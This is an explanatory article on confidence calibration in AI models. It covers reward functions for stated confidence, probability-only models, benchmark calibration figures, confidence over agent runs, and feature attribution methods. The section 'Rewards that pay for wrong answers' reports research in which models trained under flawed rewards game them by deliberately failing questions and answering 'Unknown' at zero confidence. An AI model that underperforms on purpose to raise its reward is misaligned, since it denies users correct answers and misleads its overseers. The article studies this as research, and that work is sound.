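A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never negative and is zero when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose the probabilities of 70% and 28% for the patient in the table are accurate. Recommending intensive care with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49, and recommending the ward with 28% confidence has an expected reward of 0.08. Claiming 100% confidence in intensive care would lower the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.40.

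Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would sometimes have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering general knowledge, science and maths.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
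|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was trained only for correctness, its accuracy and ECE added up to 100% in both settings, which suggests that it stated nearly total confidence in every answer. The combined reward removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to 21 percentage points, which is still large. The confidences on these questions were also inconsistent, since they often added up to more than 100% when Damani and colleagues sampled several incompatible answers to the same question.

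Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

Other researchers have found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used the reward to train the same base model on maths problems, then tested it on six maths benchmarks. Replacing a correctness-only reward with this one lowered ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 and accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, accuracy fell further, from 59.5% to 52.1%. The proof shows that the most accurate answer earns the highest reward, but it does not guarantee that training will find that answer. Lee and Lee's own method also requires the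 model to state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises it if this confidence is high when the answer is wrong. With this method, the first model reached an ECE of 0.18 and an accuracy of 56.5%.

If a model gives a doctor one diagnosis with 40% confidence, the doctor doesn't know which diagnoses make up the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model suggests tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of simulated medical cases, its three suggestions included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a single-answer model. It also used less than half as many tokens. However, its first suggestion was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Its lists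 also lack the coverage guarantee of a conformal prediction set.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The combined reward needs to include a point for correctness because the Brier penalty alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that has a 70% chance of being correct and reports 70% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.21. It could reduce the penalty to zero by giving a useless answer that has no chance of being correct and reporting 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated.

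Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that a point for correctness does not always prevent it. If developers double the Brier penalty, the best expected reward becomes 2p² − p instead of p². This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model earns more by deliberately failing those questions. Subtracting the log loss instead moves the cut-off up to about 65%. They tested these rewards on a model with 3 billion weights, using another modified version of HotpotQA. Its accuracy was:

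| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave up most often on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some of its final replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Doubling the Brier penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost nothing on a harder set. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset and miss the problem.

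Tan and colleagues prove that averaging Kalai's scoring rule over many thresholds always produces a reward under which the model never gains by failing on purpose. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is one of these averages. If the threshold t is drawn at random with probability density proportional to 1 − t, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, its average score is 1 − (1 − q)² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong.

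Other thresholds penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of the experiments, the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. A hospital could use this to get a model that errs towards caution.

Even with a sound reward, a model can still state mostly the same few high confidence values. Reinforcement learning adjusts only behaviour that the model already shows, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 30% once in a thousand replies, it has little chance to learn when 30% is right. When they trained a model with the combined reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had moved its usual confidence values closer to its average accuracy without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy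 was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To address this, they first train the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the target confidence for each reply halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own result. If 30 of the 50 replies are correct, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the targets average 60% across all 50. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and the ranking of answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

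### What trained confidence measures

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They gave each of ten models a probe and a small set of adjustable weights, then trained both on multiple-choice questions to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. On topics left out of the training data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, up from 0.04. Part of that rise may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of asking the model to state a number.

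The trained confidence mixed two different signals. One was accuracy. The other was output consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For M options with probabilities p,

consistency = 1 − H(p)/log M

where H is the entropy, calculated with the same base of logarithm. Suppose a model gives the 31-year-old woman 97% for "home", 2% for the ward and 1% for intensive care. Its accuracy on her case is 0.01, because intensive care is correct, but its consistency is 0.86. A doctor would be very badly served by a confidence estimate that followed the second number.

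Confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when the test questions differed from the training data. One model trained on medical questions gave confidences that correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy on medical topics it had not seen. It strongly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues trained the same model on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead.

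The pattern also held across more than 38,000 individual questions. As the questions got further from the training data, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy. Models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. Yax and colleagues suggest this is because a model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but can learn how often it is right about a subject only from examples of that subject.

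This makes trained confidence on unfamiliar questions resemble semantic entropy, with much less computation. It can detect uncertainty in a single run, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. The study covered fairly small models that answered factual questions without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. But consistent errors would be just as hard to detect in any model that is as confident in false answers as in true ones.

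### Models that return only probabilities

Some developers now sell models that output calibrated probabilities and no text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. A customer supplies information and a question with a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. It can also place the information on a scale or give the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the reward, the training data or the network's design.

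The largest test of Jev so far comes from the University of Bonn. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 datasets, making 346,009 requests for less than $10. They found its probabilities for multiple-choice questions well calibrated. Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 27 of the datasets, although many of the differences were small.

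Jev's yes-or-no probabilities were harder to use. Deußer and colleagues tested whether Jev could detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. Jev almost always ranked attacks above harmless texts, with an AUROC of 0.982. At a 50% cut-off, however, it caught only half of the attacks, though it raised no false alarms. A lower cut-off would have caught more. This doesn't prove that the probabilities were miscalibrated, because even with good calibration, about 35% of the texts given a 35% probability would be attacks. But a customer who uses 50% as the default cut-off could miss those attacks.

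Jev's answers also depend on the names of the options. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which researchers swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no". This changed about half of Jev's answers, compared with at most 6.5% for models fine-tuned for such decisions. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues work for the software company Softplan and are developing a model similar to Jev. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that TypeSafe's guarantee covers only the form of the output. Jev always returns one of the listed options, even when swapping the labels has reversed its decision, so a check on the output's form can't catch the mistake.

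Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on Jev and similar models from the days after the launch. The models' clearest advantages were speed and cost. None of the papers showed that this kind of output was inherently more accurate than reading option probabilities from a comparable language model. In the most closely matched comparison, researchers trained the same language model both ways, and both versions had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling. One paper found that Jev's confidence was least informative on adversarial examples and on questions without a reference answer, both cases where a customer would particularly want a warning.

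Much of this evidence is only a few weeks old. *TypedBench* (October 2026) argues that existing evaluations do not directly test calibration. It proposes comparing a model's ECE with the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same number of questions, so that noise in small bins is not mistaken for miscalibration. Customers will also need to check calibration on their own data. Antunes and colleagues fitted a temperature for their model on synthetic examples, which lowered the ECE on similar multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033. On a public dataset of short requests, the same temperature nearly doubled the log loss, from 0.123 to 0.232.

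### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

The most widely quoted calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, which maintains the leaderboard, asks each model to state its confidence and calculates a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026:

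| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

These errors are large. A model that was right 46% of the time and stated 96% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 50%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the benchmark is unusually harsh. Its organisers selected questions that earlier leading models got wrong, which favours questions that seem easier than they are. The research organisation FutureHouse also estimated in July 2025 that the official answers to about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question counts as overconfident.

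Claude Opus 4.6 had very different results on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test published in July that uses a small private set of multiple-choice questions. It had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and those that spent more effort on reasoning were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The same model can be badly overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another, so a single published figure is weak evidence of how it would perform in triage.

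Models from different developers also still differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models that search for evidence before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% in nearly all its answers and was correct about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material.

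Researchers have also begun to test confidence on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (November 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model forecast its chance of success on each one, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit removed 13. Its forecasts separated the conjectures it settled from the others only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.714.

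## Confidence at every step of a pipeline or agent

Each confidence estimate described so far applies to one answer. In the slide, Mallah asked for "pervasive" confidence quantification, which matters when an output is long or a system has several parts. A discharge letter can have the right diagnosis and the wrong dose. A self-driving car combines the outputs of several models before it brakes. An agent (here, a language model that plans, uses tools and acts repeatedly) may take 50 steps before anyone learns whether it succeeded.

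### Parts of an output

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score to each amino acid, or residue, in the chain that makes up a protein. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue would match an experimental one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) compares the scores with the actual match for 2.76 million residues in 10,215 held-out protein chains and reports that the scores are well calibrated. Because a residue's position can be more or less accurate, calibration here means that the predicted score agrees with the measured one. By the usual convention, which *Fold or flop* (2026) sets out, a score of 90 or more counts as very high confidence and one below 50 as very low.

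A high score for every residue does not guarantee that the whole shape is right. Many proteins contain several domains, compact units that fold separately. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* explains that a prediction can be accurate within each domain and still put the domains in the wrong position relative to each other. AlphaFold also estimates a position error for each pair of residues. The estimate for residues A and B is how far B would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up at A. A protein of 400 residues has 400 local scores and 160,000 pairwise error estimates. If these errors are low within two domains but high between them, a biologist can rely on the shape of each domain but not on how the two fit together. *Non-synonymous SNPs variants of PRKCG and its association with oncogenes*, a study of a protein linked to liver cancer, uses a map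 of these errors in this way.

### Components of a system

A self-driving car usually has a perception component that identifies nearby objects, a prediction component that forecasts their movements, and a decision component that plans the car's own movements. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that each component should accept probabilities from the one before it and pass probabilities on. In the paper's example, a car is approaching an intersection and its perception component fails to notice that an oncoming car is signalling a turn.

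Suppose perception gives a 60% probability that the oncoming car is not signalling and a 40% probability that it is. If 90% of signalling cars turn across the lane, and 5% of the others do, the probability of a turn is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%. A pipeline that passes on only the likelier label, "not signalling", would estimate 5%, and the vehicle might not slow down. If the car is in fact signalling, perception favours the wrong label in both cases, but passing on the probabilities allows the decision component to act cautiously.

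This takes a lot of computation. The obvious method is to pass on a sample of possible scenes, but with 100 scenes and 100 possible movements for each, the planner must consider 10,000 futures within a fraction of a second. McAllister and colleagues call finding an efficient alternative an open problem. They knew of no earlier work on predicting movements from uncertain perception, although roboticists had long produced probabilistic outputs. They also want every component to use Bayesian deep learning, since the uncertainties from methods such as ensembles may not combine meaningfully. But Bayesian deep learning also relies on approximations, and their errors can build up along the pipeline.

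A fatal crash the following year shows how much information a pipeline can lose between components. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified her:

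| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
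| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. Each new label therefore removed the evidence that the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane. When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at her phone.

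Because of the lost time, the car could no longer stop before reaching her. At the braking limits the NTSB gives, it needed about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from her when the system first labelled her a bicycle and about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency. A prediction component that considered several labels together could have kept one continuous track of her movement.

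But the crash only illustrates the argument for passing on probabilities; it does not prove it. The timeline lists labels without probabilities, so the perception system may have assigned a high probability to each wrong label. Uber later fixed the tracking fault more simply, by keeping an object's history when its label changed. Better probabilities also would not have removed the one-second delay. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for several contributing failures.

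### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

An agent's steps also depend on each other. The simplest way to estimate its chance of success is to multiply together its confidence in each step. If all 20 steps of a run must succeed, and each independently has a 95% chance, the run has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success.

Without independence, even perfectly calibrated steps can give the wrong total. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and reports 50% confidence in each. The product is 25%. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

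P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a triage agent finds a patient's record and then recommends a level of care, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Opening the wrong record tends to make the recommendation wrong too, so the outcomes of the two steps are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5%, compared with the 81% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

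Multiplying the steps' probabilities does give the right result if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. The triage agent's second step succeeds 95% of the time when the first has, so both succeed 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). However, developers can estimate these conditional probabilities only from runs in which every earlier step succeeded. If 5% of those runs fail at each step, about 36 of every 100 are left after 20 steps. The calculation also assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, but many agents can retry. Developers could instead count a step as successful if the run can still succeed after it, but nobody can observe that while the agent is working.

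Errors in the step confidences also compound. If an agent reports 99% confidence for steps that succeed 95% of the time, multiplying over 20 steps gives 82% instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four questions and found that calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the only setting where they measured a positive correlation between errors, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

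Correlation between step outcomes mattered more on longer tasks in which each action changed what the agent could do next. For one agent in a simulated household, the product of the actual step success rates over 50 steps was 14%, but 27% of runs had no failed step, because successful steps tended to occur in the same runs.

Dependence also causes problems for conformal prediction, because an agent's tenth step depends on its first nine, so the steps are not exchangeable. Developers can treat each complete run as one case, provided that new tasks come from the same population and the agent does not change. The guarantee then covers finished runs but not individual steps, which happen while someone might still be able to intervene. Lin and colleagues list guarantees for dependent steps as an open problem.

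### Checking confidence during a run

A more direct approach is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the calibration of these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A trajectory is a run's full sequence of actions and observations, and a checkpoint is a point at which the agent gives a forecast. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over the forecasts from all checkpoints, each paired with the final outcome of its run, so it needs no labels for individual steps.

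They tested four models. Two answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, with up to six steps per question to search for articles and give an answer. The other two worked on ALFWorld, the simulated household, with up to 50 steps per task. Each gap in the table is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Runs | Average steps | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
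|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 300 | 3.2 | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 300 | 2.7 | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 512 | 33.5 | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 416 | 38.3 | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models became much more overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued towards the 50-step limit. An agent still working after 40 steps was therefore probably going to fail, but its forecasts did not drop enough to reflect this.

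Pooling the forecasts from all checkpoints let Qwen2.5-32B's early underconfidence partly cancel its later overconfidence, which gave a TC-ECE of 0.125. Isotonic regression on the pooled forecasts reduced this to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only the pooled figure would have missed it.

Lin and colleagues then compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that predicted success from only the number of steps taken so far. They also tested the product of the agent's stated confidences in its individual steps. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts rank checkpoints from successful runs above those from failed ones.

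| Model | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated by the agent | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
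| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated by the agent | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated forecasts on every measure. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is worse than guessing, so its higher forecasts tended to accompany failure. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number but were less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which was no better than guessing on such short runs, but its forecasts were much worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

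The baseline has to leave out a run's total length, because nobody knows it until the run ends. Including it would have made the baseline look much better, since Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of three-step runs and 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit.

Recalibration did not make Llama's forecasts useful. Isotonic regression brought their TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast of about 11%, the average success rate across checkpoints. Like the triage model that gives every answer 68% confidence, these forecasts are calibrated but do little to separate likely successes from likely failures.

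The household task also shows how early a warning needs to come. A built-in planner could calculate how many actions remained, so Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased that number. The first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step, both models' stated confidence in their action was about 85%. In around 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it completed the task in at most 10% of them because it had used too many of its 50 steps recovering.

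The evidence for long runs comes from two small open-weight models in one simulated environment, and Gemini attempted only the short task. The results are a good reason to check late forecasts separately, but they do not show how a leading model's confidence behaves over 50 steps.

### Other estimates for a whole run

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways to turn step confidences into a score for the whole run: the last value, the lowest and the average. Suppose an agent has 95% confidence in 19 steps and 30% in one near the middle. The last value is 95%, the average is 92% and the lowest is 30%. Using the lowest value reflects the idea that a run is only as reliable as its least reliable step. This score can still be much too high. If 20 independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the lowest value is 95%, but the chance that all of them succeed is only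 36%. The paper also tests two methods on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The method that reduces the agent's overconfidence as the run proceeds had the best calibration, and the one that has the agent reflect when it is uncertain had the best Brier score.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), learns from completed runs instead of using a formula chosen in advance. It needs access to the probability of every token the agent generates during a run. It uses these to calculate features of the whole run, such as how stable the probabilities are, and a simple model converts the features into a chance of success. Lin and colleagues report that its developers tested it on eight benchmarks, including tasks from new domains. Lin and colleagues did not include it in their own comparison, so how well it performs against the step number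 is unknown.

A model trained on one agent's runs may be miscalibrated for another agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate question to test. It also cites earlier work in which uncertainty estimates were informative only when a run was nearly complete. Warnings based on such estimates would come too late for most of the household errors.

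Repeated sampling helps with single answers, but it takes a lot of compute for agents. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. Repeating a whole run may be impossible, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't start again from the same situation.

### What components should pass on

Researchers disagree about how much information about uncertainty one part of a system should give the next. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that a single uncertainty score is not enough for an agent that talks to people, and neither are separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a nurse types "woman, breathless, 84". The 84 could be her age or her oxygen saturation, and no amount of training data would settle which, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric.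 But the agent can remove it by asking the nurse. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning in a conversation.

Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to describe the competing possibilities, explain why they are unsure and suggest what would resolve the question. This gives a person more to act on than "60%", but it is harder to check. An agent might repeat a list that is common in its training data and has little to do with its own uncertainty about a particular patient. They accept that a calibrated number is better when the recipient is another program, which can easily compare it with a threshold.

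McAllister and colleagues would have every component pass on a full probability distribution. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, want a distribution in only one place, the controller that decides which model or tool to use next. The language models and tools stay as they are. The controller keeps a probability for each possible outcome of the task and treats every message as evidence:

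new probability ∝ old probability × (probability of the message given that outcome)^α

The exponent α sets how much weight a source gets. Suppose a controller starts with a 50% probability that a program works. A reviewing agent approves 80% of working programs and 40% of faulty ones. With α = 1, its approval raises the probability to 67%, and a second, independent approval would raise it to 80%. But if the second reviewer is the same model with the same prompt, it may repeat the first one's mistake. If it always gives the same verdict, its approval adds no information and the probability should stay at 67%. An α of 0.5 for the second approval would give 74%, a compromise for reviewers whose errors partly overlap.

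This avoids rebuilding every component, but the controller needs records of past messages and outcomes to learn how reliable each source is. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can become overconfident if it misjudges that reliability or counts overlapping evidence twice. They also concede that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that agents perform worse without an explicit layer of probabilities. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found no agent that implements the proposal, though they wrongly describe it as requiring a distribution from every component.

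The Uber system needed at least the competing labels and a continuous track of the woman's movement, which a single confidence in "bicycle" would not have provided. One calibrated forecast may be enough for a controller that only decides whether to let an agent continue, and it is much easier to obtain. In the HotpotQA experiment, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to make the forecasts better calibrated than the agent's own, and 200 almost always were. More labels did not make the forecasts better at distinguishing successful runs from failures.

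## Attributing a decision to its input features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. A confidence estimate, even a well-calibrated one, doesn't show which parts of the input led to the output.

The scores depend on which output they explain. A blood oxygen saturation of 91% might raise a patient's predicted probability of going to the ward and lower that of going home, so it would get a positive score for the first and a negative score for the second. The scores also depend on what the patient is compared with. If a 78-year-old man has a saturation of 85%, his age and his oxygen both raise his predicted chance of needing intensive care compared with the average patient. Compared with another 78-year-old whose saturation is 97%, only his oxygen does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements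 between attribution methods to choices like these, which users rarely see.

A feature can matter to one decision, to the model overall or to the real-world outcome. Suppose the triage model sends everyone under 40 home and uses blood oxygen for everyone else. Oxygen is then its most important feature overall but contributes nothing to the decision about the 31-year-old woman, yet her low oxygen is the reason she needs intensive care. The methods below mostly explain single decisions, and they describe the model rather than the patient. A high score for oxygen means that the output depends on the recorded value, not that giving a patient oxygen would keep them out of intensive care.

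### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method hides a feature and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the triage model uses only age and oxygen, and gives the 78-year-old these chances of needing intensive care:

| Features known | Chance of intensive care |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Oxygen | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Hiding his oxygen level lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.30, so oxygen scores 0.50. Hiding his age lowers it to 0.50, so age scores 0.30. The scores add up to 0.80, although the two features together raised the chance by only 0.60. Low oxygen in an old patient adds 0.20 beyond what the two features add separately, and this method counts that 0.20 twice.

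Hiding one feature at a time can also miss features altogether. If the model also used breathing rate, and either low oxygen or fast breathing were enough for it to choose intensive care, then hiding just one would not change the decision for a patient with both, so both features would score zero.

For images, the method is known as occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a picture and recording the classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the classifier recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. In the version that *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out, every pixel under the square receives

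1 − (probability with the square) / (original probability)

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, each covered pixel receives 0.75. The program adds up each pixel's amounts over all positions of the square and scales the totals to sum to 1. The result depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Each position also requires another run of the model.

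### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes very slightly. In a neural network, one backward pass, the calculation developers already use for training, computes the gradients for all the inputs, so this method takes much less computation than occlusion.

However, a gradient can be zero for a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the function would be 0 if x were 0. A triage model could behave similarly if its predicted chance of intensive care stopped rising once oxygen saturation fell below 80%. For a patient at 75%, a slight change in oxygen would not change the prediction, so the gradient for oxygen would be zero.

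Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline input to the actual one:

1. Choose a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.
2. Move from the baseline to the input x in a straight line, computing the gradients at many points along the way.
3. For each feature, multiply the average gradient by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

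For a model F, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by a change of 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Developers can use this property to check whether they have computed the gradient at enough points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to bring the sum within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), but up to 1,000 for a translation model.

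Choosing a baseline is difficult. A black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline because the two values are the same, even if the model recognised a disease from a dark patch on a scan. In newborn triage, a baseline of zeros would represent a baby with no oxygen in the blood.

Integrated gradients helped Sundararajan and colleagues find faults in networks. In one that predicted whether molecules would act on a protein, the method gave several atoms identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms and their bonds. Another network had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign that a question called for a yes-or-no answer.

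### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It approximates the model near one input with a linear formula that a person can read:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing random parts, and run the model on each.
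3. Weight each variant by its similarity to the original.
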